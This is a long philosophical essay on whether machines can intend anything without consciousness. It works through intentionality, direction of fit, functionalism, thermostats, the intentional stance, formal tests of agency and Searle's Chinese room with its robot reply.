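# Can a Machine Intend Anything Without Being Conscious?

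## Aboutness, intention and consciousness: the question and its terms

To intend something is to be set on doing it or bringing it about. People ascribe intentions to each other, to defendants in court, and now commonly to computer programs, from chess engines to language models. Whether programs literally have intentions depends on what an intention is. If it is a matter of how a system's internal states combine to produce behaviour, a computer could have one. If it also requires consciousness, or a kind of thought that no programmer supplied, a machine might plan very well without intending anything.

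A person comes home with six bottles of beer and intends to put them in the fridge. She can say what she is going to do without first observing herself. She moves the milk because the bottles will not fit otherwise, and if the phone rings, she answers it and then returns to the bottles. Suppose a household robot has the same job. Its software holds a description of the state to reach (bottles inside, door closed) and a description of the present state (bottles on the counter, shelf full). A planning program searches through sequences of movements, such as opening the door, shifting the milk and gripping a bottle, until it finds one that leads from the present state to the required one. The robot carries out the sequence, and when a bottle slips from the gripper, the program computes a new one.

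A bystander could say that the person and the robot are both trying to get the beer into the fridge. If asked why, the person would mention cold beer and the evening ahead, but the robot's software has no entry for either. The dispute is over whether the bystander's description is true of the robot in the same sense as it is of the person and, if not, what the robot lacks.

### Intentionality and intention

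Much of the confusion in this debate comes from two similar words, "intentionality" and "intention". "Intentionality" is the philosophers' term for aboutness, a state's property of being about something or directed at it. *Intentionality* (Speaks, 2007) gives everyday examples: a name is about its bearer, the lines on a street map are about the streets, and the needle of a fuel gauge is about the fuel in the tank. The name "Zeus" also counts, although there is no Zeus, because it purports to be about someone.

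An intention is one kind of state that has this property. The person with the beer intends to fill the fridge, believes that the fridge is running, hopes that the shelf will hold and fears that the bottles will freeze. All four states are about something, but only the first is an intention. The words "intention" and "intentionality" share a Latin root, *tendere*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains the second term by picturing the mind as a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets. Confusingly, some philosophical prose also uses the verb "intend" for aboutness in general. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl* gives an example in the vocabulary of Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, in which Jack "intended the bird as a blue jay". This means that Jack saw or thought of the bird as a blue jay, and implies no plan.

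An intention has to be about something, so anyone who shows that a machine's states are not about anything has also shown that the machine has no intentions. But a machine whose states are about things may still have no intentions, just as a street map is about streets and intends nothing.

In *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* (1874), Franz Brentano wrote that every mental phenomenon contains an object within itself. In love someone loves something, and in judgement someone affirms or denies something. The object need not exist, since people can admire Sherlock Holmes. Brentano added that no physical phenomenon has anything like this feature, which made aboutness the mark of the mental. Speaks divides the claim into two parts and raises a problem for each. The first part is that all mental states are about something. Pains and itches look like counterexamples, though a defender can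 answer that a pain is felt in some part of the body and so may be about that part. The second part is that everything with aboutness is a mental state, which is false as it stands, because maps and fuel gauges are about things but are not mental states.

The usual way to repair Brentano's claim is to distinguish original from derived intentionality. A fuel gauge's needle is about fuel only because engineers built the gauge and drivers read it, so its aboutness derives from theirs. A driver's belief that the tank is empty is about the tank in its own right. Brentano's defenders can then say that only mental states have original intentionality. Whether the robot has thoughts about beer then depends on which kind of intentionality its description of the fridge has. If it is derived, like the needle's, the thoughts about beer belong to the robot's programmers and not to the robot. John Searle,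 the best-known critic of machine understanding, argued for this conclusion.

Brentano is also often taken to have held that nothing non-mental could explain original aboutness. Most recent theorists disagree, and Speaks quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor for the standard view: "If aboutness is real, it must really be something else." Theorists who agree with Fodor have no reason to rule machines out in advance, but they still have to explain what that something else is.

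### Direction of fit

The belief that the beer is in the fridge and the intention to put it there are about the same bottles and the same fridge. They differ in which should change when the mental state and the world disagree. The classic illustration comes from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), in which a man goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical. But if both lists say "butter" and the basket holds margarine, the detective corrects the mismatch by changing his list, as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. The shopper cannot correct his by crossing out "butter", because his mistake lies in what he did. Philosophers now call this difference direction of fit, meaning that a belief should match the world, whereas the world should come to match an intention.

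Searle described the difference in terms of responsibility, as Kissine (2007) reports. When a belief does not match the world, the fault lies with the believer, but when an intention or a desire is not fulfilled, the fault lies with the world, at least from the subject's viewpoint. Desires and intentions thus have the same direction of fit, so that alone cannot distinguish them. A person can want a beer now and also want to stay sober for the drive home, but she cannot sensibly intend both. Settling on one of them is a further step, which philosophers call commitment.

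It is easy to build a machine with something that looks like both directions of fit, and the fridge robot already has it. When the camera finds a bottle on the floor, the software updates its description of the present state. If that description differs from the required state, the software runs the motors and leaves the requirement unchanged. Tekülve and Schöner (2024), in *Neural Dynamic Principles for an Intentional Embodied Agent*, went much further and organised a neural model of an agent around Searle's two directions of fit and six types of state: perception, memory, belief, desire, prior intention and intention in action. Such work makes it hard to maintain that machines cannot have separate states that play the roles of belief and intention. A critic can still object that these accounts leave out the "should" in intention. A stored description that drives motors until a difference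 disappears is a mechanism, and the standard by which a bottle on the floor counts as a failure may belong to the robot's owner.

### Three things called intention

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) opens with three forms of intention, which the beer example illustrates. The first is intention for the future. On the way home, the person intends to fill the fridge but has done nothing about it yet. The second is the intention with which someone acts, as when she moves the milk in the kitchen to make room. The third is acting intentionally. She fills the fridge intentionally, but she does not intentionally wake the dog when the clinking wakes it.

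Elizabeth Anscombe connected the three through the question "Why?", asked to find a person's reason. An action is intentional when the question applies to it, and the answer may give the intention with which the person acts. A statement about the future expresses an intention when the question applies to it too. Donald Davidson at first explained acting with an intention as acting because of a favourable attitude and a matching belief, with no separate state of intending. He later held that intending is a separate state, present both before and during the action.

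Davidson changed his mind because of what he called pure intending. A reviewer can intend to write a book review before opening the book, and may never write a word. Speaks (2009), in *Davidson on pure intending*, sets out the argument. Some intentions never lead to action, so intention can't be analysed as a feature of actions. And if a state of intending exists in those cases, it would be incredible if it played no part when people do act. Most philosophers of action have followed Davidson, but Anscombe's followers resist. Some reply that a person who intends to visit the zoo next Thursday is already, in a thin sense, on the way to doing so, which is why people say "I'm visiting the zoo on Thursday". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with a walker who intends to go home by the shortest route and has just taken a wrong turn. Taking the shortest route is now impossible, so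 the walker is no longer on the way to doing it, and it is hard to explain what the walking is aimed at without mentioning the intention. The example does not refute every version of Anscombe's view, but it makes a separate state of intending look useful.

If Davidson's later view is right, an investigator can look inside a robot for a state that does what an intention does. On Anscombe's view, calling an action intentional does not refer to any extra feature that was present at the time, so the investigator would be looking for the wrong thing. Her test is whether the question "Why?" applies, and she held that it does not apply to someone who can truly answer "I did not know I was doing that". On this view, a machine would need a kind of knowledge of what it is doing, which Anscombe called practical knowledge.

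Intending an outcome can also differ from bringing it about intentionally. A man whose job is to pump water into a house realises that the water is poisoned, but keeps pumping because that is what he is paid for. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he poisons the inhabitants intentionally without intending to. For Anscombe, however, if he says that he did not care about the poison and was only doing his job, his answer does not mark the poisoning as intentional. On both accounts, he does not intend the deaths. So if a program predicts a side effect and goes ahead anyway, that does not show that it intends the side effect.

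### Consciousness in two senses, and functionalism

Block's *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (1995) calls consciousness a mongrel concept and distinguishes two things the word covers. Phenomenal consciousness is experience. A state is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be in it, as with toothache or the taste of beer. By Block's definition of access consciousness, quoted in Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise*, a state is access conscious if a representation of its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning and for rational control of action and speech. From here on, "consciousness" without qualification means phenomenal consciousness.

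The fridge robot is at least close to being conscious in the access sense. It uses the position of a bottle to plan, to control its gripper and, if it can speak, to answer someone who asks where the beer is. Whether this control counts as "rational" is debatable. But none of this establishes that there is anything it is like to be the robot.

The distinction exposes an ambiguity in a widespread opinion. Pacherie reports in *Conscious Intentions* that many philosophers think people who do something intentionally must be aware of what they are doing, and conclude that intentions are conscious by nature. Awareness of what one is doing sounds like access, which means having the information available to report and reason with. Showing that intentions also require feeling would take a further argument. Pacherie doubts that they require even access, at least for motor intentions, which guide the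 detailed movements of a reach or a grasp and whose contents may not always be accessible to consciousness.

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, regardless of its material. The stock comparison is a mousetrap, which is anything that takes in a live mouse and gives back a caught one, whether it is made of wood or steel. A functionalist about intention would say that an intention is, roughly, a state that is caused by wants and beliefs, prompts a search for means, rules out incompatible plans, and ends when the agent has done the thing or finds it impossible. On this view, a robot that has a state with that role has an intention. Someone can be a functionalist about intention but not about consciousness, holding that the right organisation is all there is to intending but that no amount of organisation explains the taste of beer.

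### The thesis and its opponents

The case for machine intention can now take the form of a short argument.

1. The system represents an outcome.
2. It selects actions because they lead to that outcome.
3. It holds to its selection unless it meets a reason to reconsider.
4. Intention requires nothing more.
5. So intention does not require consciousness.

The argument depends on an unstated premise, that a system without consciousness can represent, select and hold to a choice. If any of these required consciousness, intention would require it too, and the words "nothing more" would obscure this.

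Searle and Galen Strawson both hold that aboutness derives from consciousness, so they deny step 1 for any machine that lacks consciousness. On their view, the robot has a data structure, and people do the representing for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem for each position. Searle counts a state as mental only if it is available to consciousness, which excludes many of the unconscious processes that cognitive scientists study, and Noam Chomsky has attacked him for this. Strawson's criterion is phenomenal consciousness itself. The belief that 5 is a prime number would meet this criterion only if there is something it is like to believe it, and some philosophers doubt that there is.

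Others grant that the robot represents the fridge but dispute step 2. They say that the engineers chose the planning program because it gets beer into fridges, while the robot moves because current flows through its motors, and that only the first "because" is the kind that matters. Step 3 draws an objection about particular machines. Michael Bratman's theory puts commitment at the centre of intention, which gave philosophers a reason to ask whether a robot that recomputes everything each second has settled on anything. A designer could meet that objection by changing the software.

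Step 4 has the most varied opponents. Anscombe's followers will say that the robot lacks practical knowledge, those who think intentions are essentially conscious will say that it lacks awareness, and others will say that a machine pursuing its owner's ends has no ends of its own. All of them can accept every engineering fact about the robot, so showing that it plans better will not change their minds.

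Some researchers object from the opposite side that even step 1 asks for too much. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, in *The structure of intentional action*, want to recognise intentional action in humans and machines from observable data alone, without assuming any mental states. They propose five statistical measures. One is the conditional entropy H(A|E), the uncertainty about the agent's next action A that remains once an observer knows the events E in its surroundings. The entropy is 0 bits if the robot always opens the door when it sees a bottle, and 1 bit if it is equally likely to open the door or move the milk. Another measure, which they call memory, is the information that past actions carry about the present one. They treat high memory, together with a weak link to the surroundings, as a sign of commitment. They admit that no single measure suffices, since someone who picks actions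 by throwing a die would have high entropy without intending any of them. Their measures also reveal little about what the goal is, and they attach little importance to whether intentionality is original or derived. The proposal can therefore be applied to any system with a record of behaviour, but it sets aside much of what Searle and Anscombe were arguing about.

Arguments about machines in general tend to stall here because "machine" covers both a thermostat and a trading program. Five questions make the dispute specific enough to examine in a particular system.

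1. **Representation.** Does the system have an internal state that stands for an outcome, and that could stand for it wrongly?
2. **Goal direction.** Does the system act as it does because the action tends to bring the outcome about, and does it find other means when the usual ones fail?
3. **Commitment.** Does it hold to what it has chosen, reconsider only when there is reason to, and fit its further plans around the choice?
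4. **Whose goal.** Does the outcome belong to the system, or to the people who designed, own or use it?
5. **Consciousness.** Suppose that two systems are alike on all the other counts and that there is something it is like to be only one of them. Does that one intend something that the other does not?

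## The thermostat and the simple robot: when behaviour is directed at a goal

A thermostat is about the simplest machine that people describe in terms of a goal. It contains a thermometer, a stored setting and a switch that controls the boiler. Suppose its owner sets it to 20°C. The thermostat repeatedly measures the air temperature and compares it with the setting, normally with a margin so that the boiler does not keep switching on and off. With a margin of half a degree, the switch closes below 19.5°C and opens above 20.5°C. If the reading is 19.2°C, the switch closes and the boiler warms the air, which changes the next reading.

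A thermostat set to 20°C runs the boiler for longer when a window is open, although nothing in the device detects the window. A heater on a timer also warms the room, but it runs for the same hour whether the window is open or shut. Because the thermostat brings the room to about 20°C from many starting temperatures and despite many disturbances, people are tempted to say that it is trying to keep the room there.

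### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow tried to make talk of purpose scientifically respectable. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing the gap between a present state and an intended one.

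The three men classified behaviour by what can be observed from outside an object, ignoring its internal structure. They defined behaviour as any change of an object relative to its surroundings, and called it active if the object supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo behaves purposefully in this sense, but a clock does not, because its hands move towards no final condition. The torpedo's behaviour is also "teleological", their word for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the remaining error determines what the object does next. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is over too quickly for any signal from the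 frog to correct it.

The thermostat was not their example, but it fits their account. The account also removed an old objection to purposes in science, that they require a later event to cause an earlier one. The thermostat's switch is closed by the current temperature reading, not by the warmth that follows.

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) objected that the definitions fit far too much. He pointed out that an object exhibits "behaviour" under them even if it stands perfectly still while others move around it. Rosenblueth and colleagues had also left "correlation" undefined, so Taylor took it to mean any mutual relationship. On that reading, a firework that climbs under its own power and bursts beside a chimney has reached a definite correlation with the chimney. Only the phrase "may be interpreted" excludes the firework,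 and they had admitted that the phrase was vague. Requiring feedback would exclude the firework, but it wouldn't settle which of a device's many effects is the goal.

In 1950, Philosophy of Science published Taylor's comments, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Taylor's rejoinder in the same issue. Rosenblueth and Wiener described a car that follows a man along a road to run him down, and asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls guided the car instead of a driver. Taylor answered that a purpose involves a desire for some future state and a belief that the behaviour will help bring it about. Observers have to infer the desire and belief from what the car does, whereas the driver need not watch the car to learn what he is trying to do. This anticipates Anscombe's point about knowing one's own actions without observation. Yet Taylor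 did not require the belief to be conscious. If a man sits down without thinking about the chair and it collapses, people can still say he believed it would hold him.

So even this critic of machine purpose relied on belief and desire, not awareness. The next question is whether a thermostat could have beliefs and desires.

### McCarthy's thermostat

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, thought that a thermostat could have beliefs. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. On his account, a simple thermostat has three possible beliefs: that the room is too cold, too hot or all right. McCarthy conceded that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs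 to a thermostat to understand it. He used this simple case to show clearly what ascribing beliefs involves before anyone does it with a machine whose workings are only partly known.

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle mocked the idea that a hunk of metal on the wall has beliefs in the same sense as people, their spouses and their children. He argued that the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, so a theory that denies this difference must be false. He added that real beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or hesitant.

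Searle's ridicule does not by itself refute McCarthy, who claimed much less than Searle attributed to him. The list of features is a stronger objection. A person who believes that the room is cold can fetch a jumper, suspect the thermometer or blame the landlord, because that belief combines with thousands of others. The thermostat's reading only moves a switch. This looks like a large difference of degree. Searle also thought that the reading is about the temperature only because people use it that way. The discussion of the Chinese room covers this objection, which concerns original intentionality.

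### A robot that fires at blue

*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, which Scott Alexander published on LessWrong in 2011, describes a robot with a camera and a laser on a turret. The robot moves forward, sweeps the camera round and computes the average colour of the pixels. If the blue component passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires the laser at the part of the scene that looked blue, and moves on. Anyone watching would say its goal is to rid the world of blue objects.

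Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a hologram of a blue object five metres in front of it. The robot fires through the hologram, ignores the projector, and does the same on every later visit. Next he covers the camera with a lens that inverts colours. The robot neither prevents this nor corrects for it, so it now fires at yellow things. He then adds a side module with human-level intelligence, which understands holograms and lenses. The shooting does not change, because the program that controls the laser takes no input from the module. Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". In one version of his story, the Department of Homeland Security built the robot to fight terrorists in blue uniforms, so if anyone had the goal of eliminating blue, it was the department.

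Shooting at a hologram does not by itself show that the robot has no goal. A hunter who shoots at a wooden decoy is still trying to kill a duck. But the hunter stops when someone tells him it is a decoy, whereas the robot has no way to store such information. It keeps no count of blue objects and never checks whether a shot removed one.

One commenter on the post disagreed with Alexander. He argued that saying the robot has no goal because it merely runs a program is like saying it has no goal because it is made of atoms. Control theory can explain the robot's goal without showing that the goal isn't real. The controlled variable is the number of blue objects, the target value is zero, and the laser reduces the error. The Department has a goal too, but the robot still has its own. He wrote that people are aware of their goals, whereas the robot has a goal without being aware of it.

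Alexander replied that the program contains no variable for the number of blue objects. The commenter allowed that the robot had been built to be as close as possible to stimulus and response, and offered the thermostat as a clearer case. Unscrewed from the wall, it is a switch that responds to whatever temperature an experimenter applies. On the wall, its own effects come back to it through the air. If someone puts a candle near the sensor, the rest of the room goes cold while the reading stays at 20°C. (This also raises the awkward question of whether the thermostat's goal was ever the temperature of the room, or only that of the sensor.)

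Alexander seems right about this particular robot, but the commenter's remark about awareness still holds. If the robot has no goal, the reason is missing machinery rather than a lack of awareness, because the laser would still fire at yellow however aware the side module was.

Another commenter, Wei Dai, imagined a second robot that behaves identically but works differently. It models the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and gives every blue cell a negative value. Shea's *Representation and Agency* (2026) distinguishes "outcome-directedness", which depends only on behaviour, from "goal-directedness", which requires real internal representations of goals and of ways to reach them. The two robots are equally outcome-directed, but only Wei Dai's is goal-directed in Shea's sense.

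### The intentional stance and real patterns

Daniel Dennett's theory puts less weight on that difference. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, an observer uses the laws of physics and the system's material make-up. From the design stance, she assumes that it will work as its designers intended. From the intentional stance, she treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. A chess player who expects the computer to rescue its queen is using the intentional stance and doesn't need to know anything about the circuits. For Dennett, anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance is an intentional system.

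In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett answered the objection that this makes goals only a convenience for observers. He argued that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than listing the data bit by bit, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern. His example was the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off by a simple rule. Certain groups of five live cells, known as gliders, travel diagonally across the grid. Someone who tracks gliders can predict the grid with far less work than someone who applies the rule to every cell, though with some errors when a glider hits debris. In Dennett's view, beliefs and desires are real in the way that gliders are, so an observer who predicted a shopper's movements molecule by molecule would miss something true about the shopper.

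On this view, how real a goal is depends on how much it shortens the description of a system's behaviour. The intentional stance adds almost nothing for a thermostat, because the rule for its switch is already as short as any description of its goal.

### Agent or device: a worked example

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They compared two hypotheses about a system. A device maps inputs to outputs. An agent acts, with some errors, so as to achieve a goal. If both hypotheses start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

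P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g is the probability of the observed actions on the agent hypothesis and M_d their probability on the device hypothesis.

Their test world was a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, in which a triangle could move up, down, left or right. The device hypothesis is that the triangle's next move can depend only on its previous move and what is in the square ahead. The agent hypothesis is that the triangle wants one of the balloons.

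Suppose the triangle has just moved right and now takes ten more steps to the right along an empty corridor. One balloon is further ahead and the other three are behind the triangle. Under the device hypothesis, all four moves are equally likely at first, so the first step has probability 1/4. Each repetition makes the next one more likely, giving 2/5, then 3/6, and so on up to 10/13. The probability of all ten steps is the product of these fractions, 1/286.

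On the agent hypothesis, there is a 1/4 chance that the triangle wants the balloon ahead. If it does, moving right is the best action at every step. Nothing is known beforehand about how error-prone the agent is, so the first best action has probability 1/2, the next 2/3, and so on up to 10/11, which multiply to 1/11. The product is 1/44, and the other three goals add almost nothing. So

P(agent | behaviour) = (1/44) / (1/44 + 1/286) ≈ 0.87.

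If all four balloons are instead behind the triangle and its movements are unchanged, the device hypothesis still gives 1/286. On the agent hypothesis, every step is a mistake, and the probability that the triangle is an agent falls to about 0.0004. The ten steps are evidence of a goal only if they lead somewhere an agent might want to go.

In experiments by Orseau and colleagues, one triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, and its path was about 940 times as probable on the agent hypothesis as on the device hypothesis. Another ran in circles for 25 steps, which favoured the device hypothesis by a factor of hundreds of millions. A third seemed to head for one balloon, then turned towards another. It looked like a device when the model required agents to keep a single goal, but clearly like an agent when the model let them occasionally change goals.

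They placed the thermostat on a "knife edge" because the device description, "if it is colder than the setting, heat", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep it close to the setting". Their opposite example was the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays at a high level even without searching ahead. Describing the network as a device takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but describing it as an agent only takes saying that it wants to win at Go. There can therefore be a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward a purely reactive system.

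That result gives reason to doubt that the comparison can separate a goal from a rule. The comparison scores what a system did and ignores how. It also has only two categories, so it gave a triangle moving at random a 0.92 probability of being a device, although neither hypothesis predicted the triangle's path well.

### Changing what an action does

A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfectly suited to stopping the water. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use this example against the compression approach, which may count such an accident as agency because it is based only on actual behaviour. They propose instead that an agent is a system that would change its policy, the rule by which it picks its actions, if those actions had different effects. The rock is not an agent by this test, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were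 wider.

Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse in the middle of three squares. Cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, 0.3. If the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse reaches its chosen side only a quarter of the time, choosing right gives it a 0.3 chance and choosing left 0.7. A mouse that is after the cheese and has learned about the ice will switch to the left, while a mouse with a fixed habit of turning right will not. Kenton and colleagues require the mouse to be "aware" of the change, but it can become aware in their sense by learning from repeated trials, which need not involve conscious experience.

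By this criterion, a finished thermostat is not an agent. If its heater is replaced with a cooler, the switch still closes at 19.2°C and stays closed as the room gets colder. But the designers would have wired the thermostat differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. The same holds for many programs trained by reinforcement learning. Training uses rewards to adapt a program's policy to the effects of its actions, but the policy is usually frozen afterwards.

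Alexander's robot fails in the same way. If its laser painted things blue, it would go on firing, while the Department of Homeland Security would take it back to the workshop. The fridge robot passes if its software can learn that the door now slides instead of swinging, because its planner will then produce different movements, but it fails if its model of doors is fixed. The verdict therefore depends on where an investigator draws the boundary of the system. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, since simple agents often derive much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. A positive result may therefore be about the designers rather than the machine.

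### Real agency or a manner of speaking

A sceptic could still say that talk of agents is a handy shorthand and that only mechanisms exist. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, replies that agency is real, and that the need to mention it in explanations is evidence for this. Physicists believe in gravity because their best explanations require it, and he thinks the same reasoning applies to agents. Describing a system's circuits does not make a description of its goals false, any more than facts about neurons make it false that people vote for reasons. List treats the usefulness of the intentional stance as only a sign of agency, as a driving licence is a sign that someone can drive, whereas Dennett sometimes treats it as what agency consists in.

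The argument works against the sceptic who denies that a machine is an agent just because it runs an algorithm, since the same reasoning would rule out human agency. It is less useful for deciding which machines are agents. List does not treat a thermostat or a chess computer as a choice-making agent, because explanations that don't mention agency work equally well and are arguably simpler. He would treat a system as one if it were so complex that such explanations were practically infeasible. But what is feasible depends partly on who is explaining. If engineers found a short description of AlphaGo's policy network, the case for its agency would weaken, though the network would be the same. List can reply that only the evidence would have changed, but then something other than infeasibility must make a system an agent. His own definitions suggest that an agent has internal states that represent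 how things are and how they are to be, and that these states affect what it does.

The ranking looks odd by that standard. A chess program that compares possible moves has an explicit objective and would move differently if that objective changed, yet its transparency counts against it, while opacity counts in favour of a network that reacts without searching. Even the thermostat's setting makes the required difference, since turning it down to 15°C would stop the boiler from firing at 19.2°C. Indispensability is therefore decent evidence that a complicated system has goals, but its absence is poor evidence that a simple system has no goals.

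List also holds that agency does not require consciousness, but this follows from how he chooses to define agency. He prefers "thin" concepts, which have few built-in assumptions. He acknowledges that some philosophers think agency or intentionality does require consciousness, and his argument gives them no reason to change their minds.

### From a goal to an intention

A goal-directed system acts because of an outcome in the fairly clear sense that it would act differently if its action no longer led to that outcome. None of the tests for this depends on whether the system has experiences. A finished thermostat acts because of an outcome only in the sense that its engineers built it to produce that outcome. Opponents who say this of all machines are wrong about a planner that can learn what its own actions do.

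However, wanting is also directed at an outcome, and it lacks the commitment that an intention involves. A thermostat has one setting and one switch, so it has nothing to decide. It cannot decide on Monday to warm the house on Thursday and then plan around that decision. Goal direction alone also doesn't determine which foreseen effects a system intends. The formal test later applied to a game-playing agent and GPT-4 addresses that question.

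Shea argues that accounts of AI agency have neglected a related requirement, that an agent's goals should not keep undoing one another. His example is a guest at a buffet who wants both food and the good opinion of friends, and who has to weigh the two in a fairly stable way to get much of either. Machines can pass every test for feedback and still fail this requirement. If a heater set to 22°C and an air conditioner set to 20°C share a room, both will run at 21°C, each moving the temperature towards its own setting, until someone switches one of them off.

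## The Chinese room in a robot body: where a machine's aboutness could come from

Few people object to Searle's claim that a thermostat's reading gets its aboutness from the people who use it. His best-known argument, the Chinese room, extends this claim to every computer program, including one that answers questions as well as a person does.

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) used the example of a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it badly burnt and leaves angrily without paying. Readers will say that he did not eat it, although the story never mentions this. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had general information about restaurants. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understands the story.

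Searle imagined doing the program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass him batches of Chinese writing, and an English rulebook tells him how to match the symbols by shape and which ones to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call what he returns answers. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and there he knows that a story is about hamburgers, while in Chinese he only matches shapes.

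The argument runs as follows.

1. A program consists of rules for handling symbols by their shape alone.
2. A man can follow any such rules, and give the right answers, without understanding Chinese.
3. A computer that runs the program has nothing relevant to understanding that the man lacks.
4. So running a program is never enough by itself for understanding, or for any other state with original aboutness.

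Searle's conclusion allows for thinking machines. He regarded the brain as one, and he thought an artificial machine with the same causal powers could think too. He denied only that running the right program is enough to make something think.

Critics at Berkeley replied that the man is one part of a system, along with the rulebook and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still not understand a word, so, Searle concluded, nothing inside him could understand either. That conclusion does not follow. A computer can simulate an older computer, and the simulated machine may open files that the host's own software cannot read. The man might likewise run a system that understands Chinese without understanding Chinese himself. His ignorance therefore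 does not settle whether the memorised system understands Chinese.

### The robot reply

Another reply, from Yale, was to put the computer inside a robot. A television camera would supply its input, and its output would move arms and legs, so the robot could walk around and hammer nails. This reply matters most for intention because Schank's program only answered questions, whereas the robot's computation would produce physical actions.

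Searle imagined himself back in the room, with some of the symbols now coming from the camera and some of those he hands out driving the motors, though nobody has told him so. If he ran the fridge robot, the camera would pick up a bottle on the counter and a string of symbols would reach him. He would look up the rule and hand out another string, and the gripper would close on the bottle. He would have no idea that there was a bottle, a gripper or a fridge. Searle wrote that the man in such a robot "doesn't intend to move the robot's arm", and he thought the system of man and robot did not intend it either.

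Searle also pointed out that anyone who answers him by adding cameras and limbs has admitted that thinking is more than manipulating symbols. That is a fair point against the thesis he was attacking, that the program alone is enough for thinking. But someone who asks whether a robot can intend to put the beer away need not defend that thesis, because the intention might belong to the program together with the camera, the gripper and the history that connected them.

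The man's ignorance proves little about that larger system, because he is doing the work of the robot's processor. Nobody expects a single nerve cell in a person's brain to know about beer, yet the person can still intend to move the milk. The man's ignorance seems more telling than the cell's only because a man is capable of knowing such things. The causal chain runs from the bottle through the symbols to the gripper whether or not he is aware of it.

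Searle's answer does work against a hastier version of the robot reply, on which adding a camera is enough to make the machine's symbols about something. The camera ensures only that bottles of beer cause certain symbols, and bottles of vinegar and photographs of beer cause them too. To explain what the symbols are about, a theory has to identify which of these causes produce them in error, and a list of causes does not do that.

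The last version he considered adds a computer that simulates every synapse of a human brain and a robot that behaves just like a person. Searle agreed that people would find it irresistible to credit this robot with aboutness, "as long as we knew nothing more about it". Once they learned that a formal program accounted for its behaviour, they would regard it as an ingenious dummy. He thought that dogs were different, because their behaviour makes no sense otherwise and their bodies consist of much the same stuff as ours. But a complete account of a dog's neurons would also explain its movements without mentioning beliefs, so the weight falls on the stuff. Searle called it an empirical question which materials have the required causal powers, and he never identified the powers. (He later tied aboutness to consciousness, a view that belongs with the philosophical zombie.)

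### Dennett's vending machine and survival robot

According to Searle, any aboutness a computer seems to have is derived, meaning that it exists only in the minds of the computer's programmers and users. Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, illustrated derived intentionality with a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. When a quarter drops in, the machine enters a state that Dennett calls Q. A well-made metal slug also produces Q, and people say the machine has made a mistake. But the machine is a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters and slugs, only because of its designers' and owners' purposes, not because of anything inside it.

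Suppose someone ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa had the same weight, size and metal as an American quarter because American mints struck both from the same stock. If a drinks company there chooses the machine because it accepts quarter-balboas, the meaning of its physical state changes without any change to the machine. The same state now counts as detecting a quarter-balboa, and an American quarter counts as a slug.

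Believers in original intentionality accept this account of drinks machines but deny that it applies to human thoughts. Dennett answered with a story about a person who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and arranges to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs energy and protection for about four hundred years. A fixed installation could not move out of the way of a new motorway, so the sleeper has the capsule put inside a giant robot. With nobody awake to steer, the robot must find its own energy, foresee dangers, make new plans and calculate when to cooperate with rival robots. It will form subsidiary goals, and another robot might persuade it to abandon its mission. But if artefacts have only derived intentionality, the robot never really plans anything, because its states get their aboutness from the job of protecting the sleeper.

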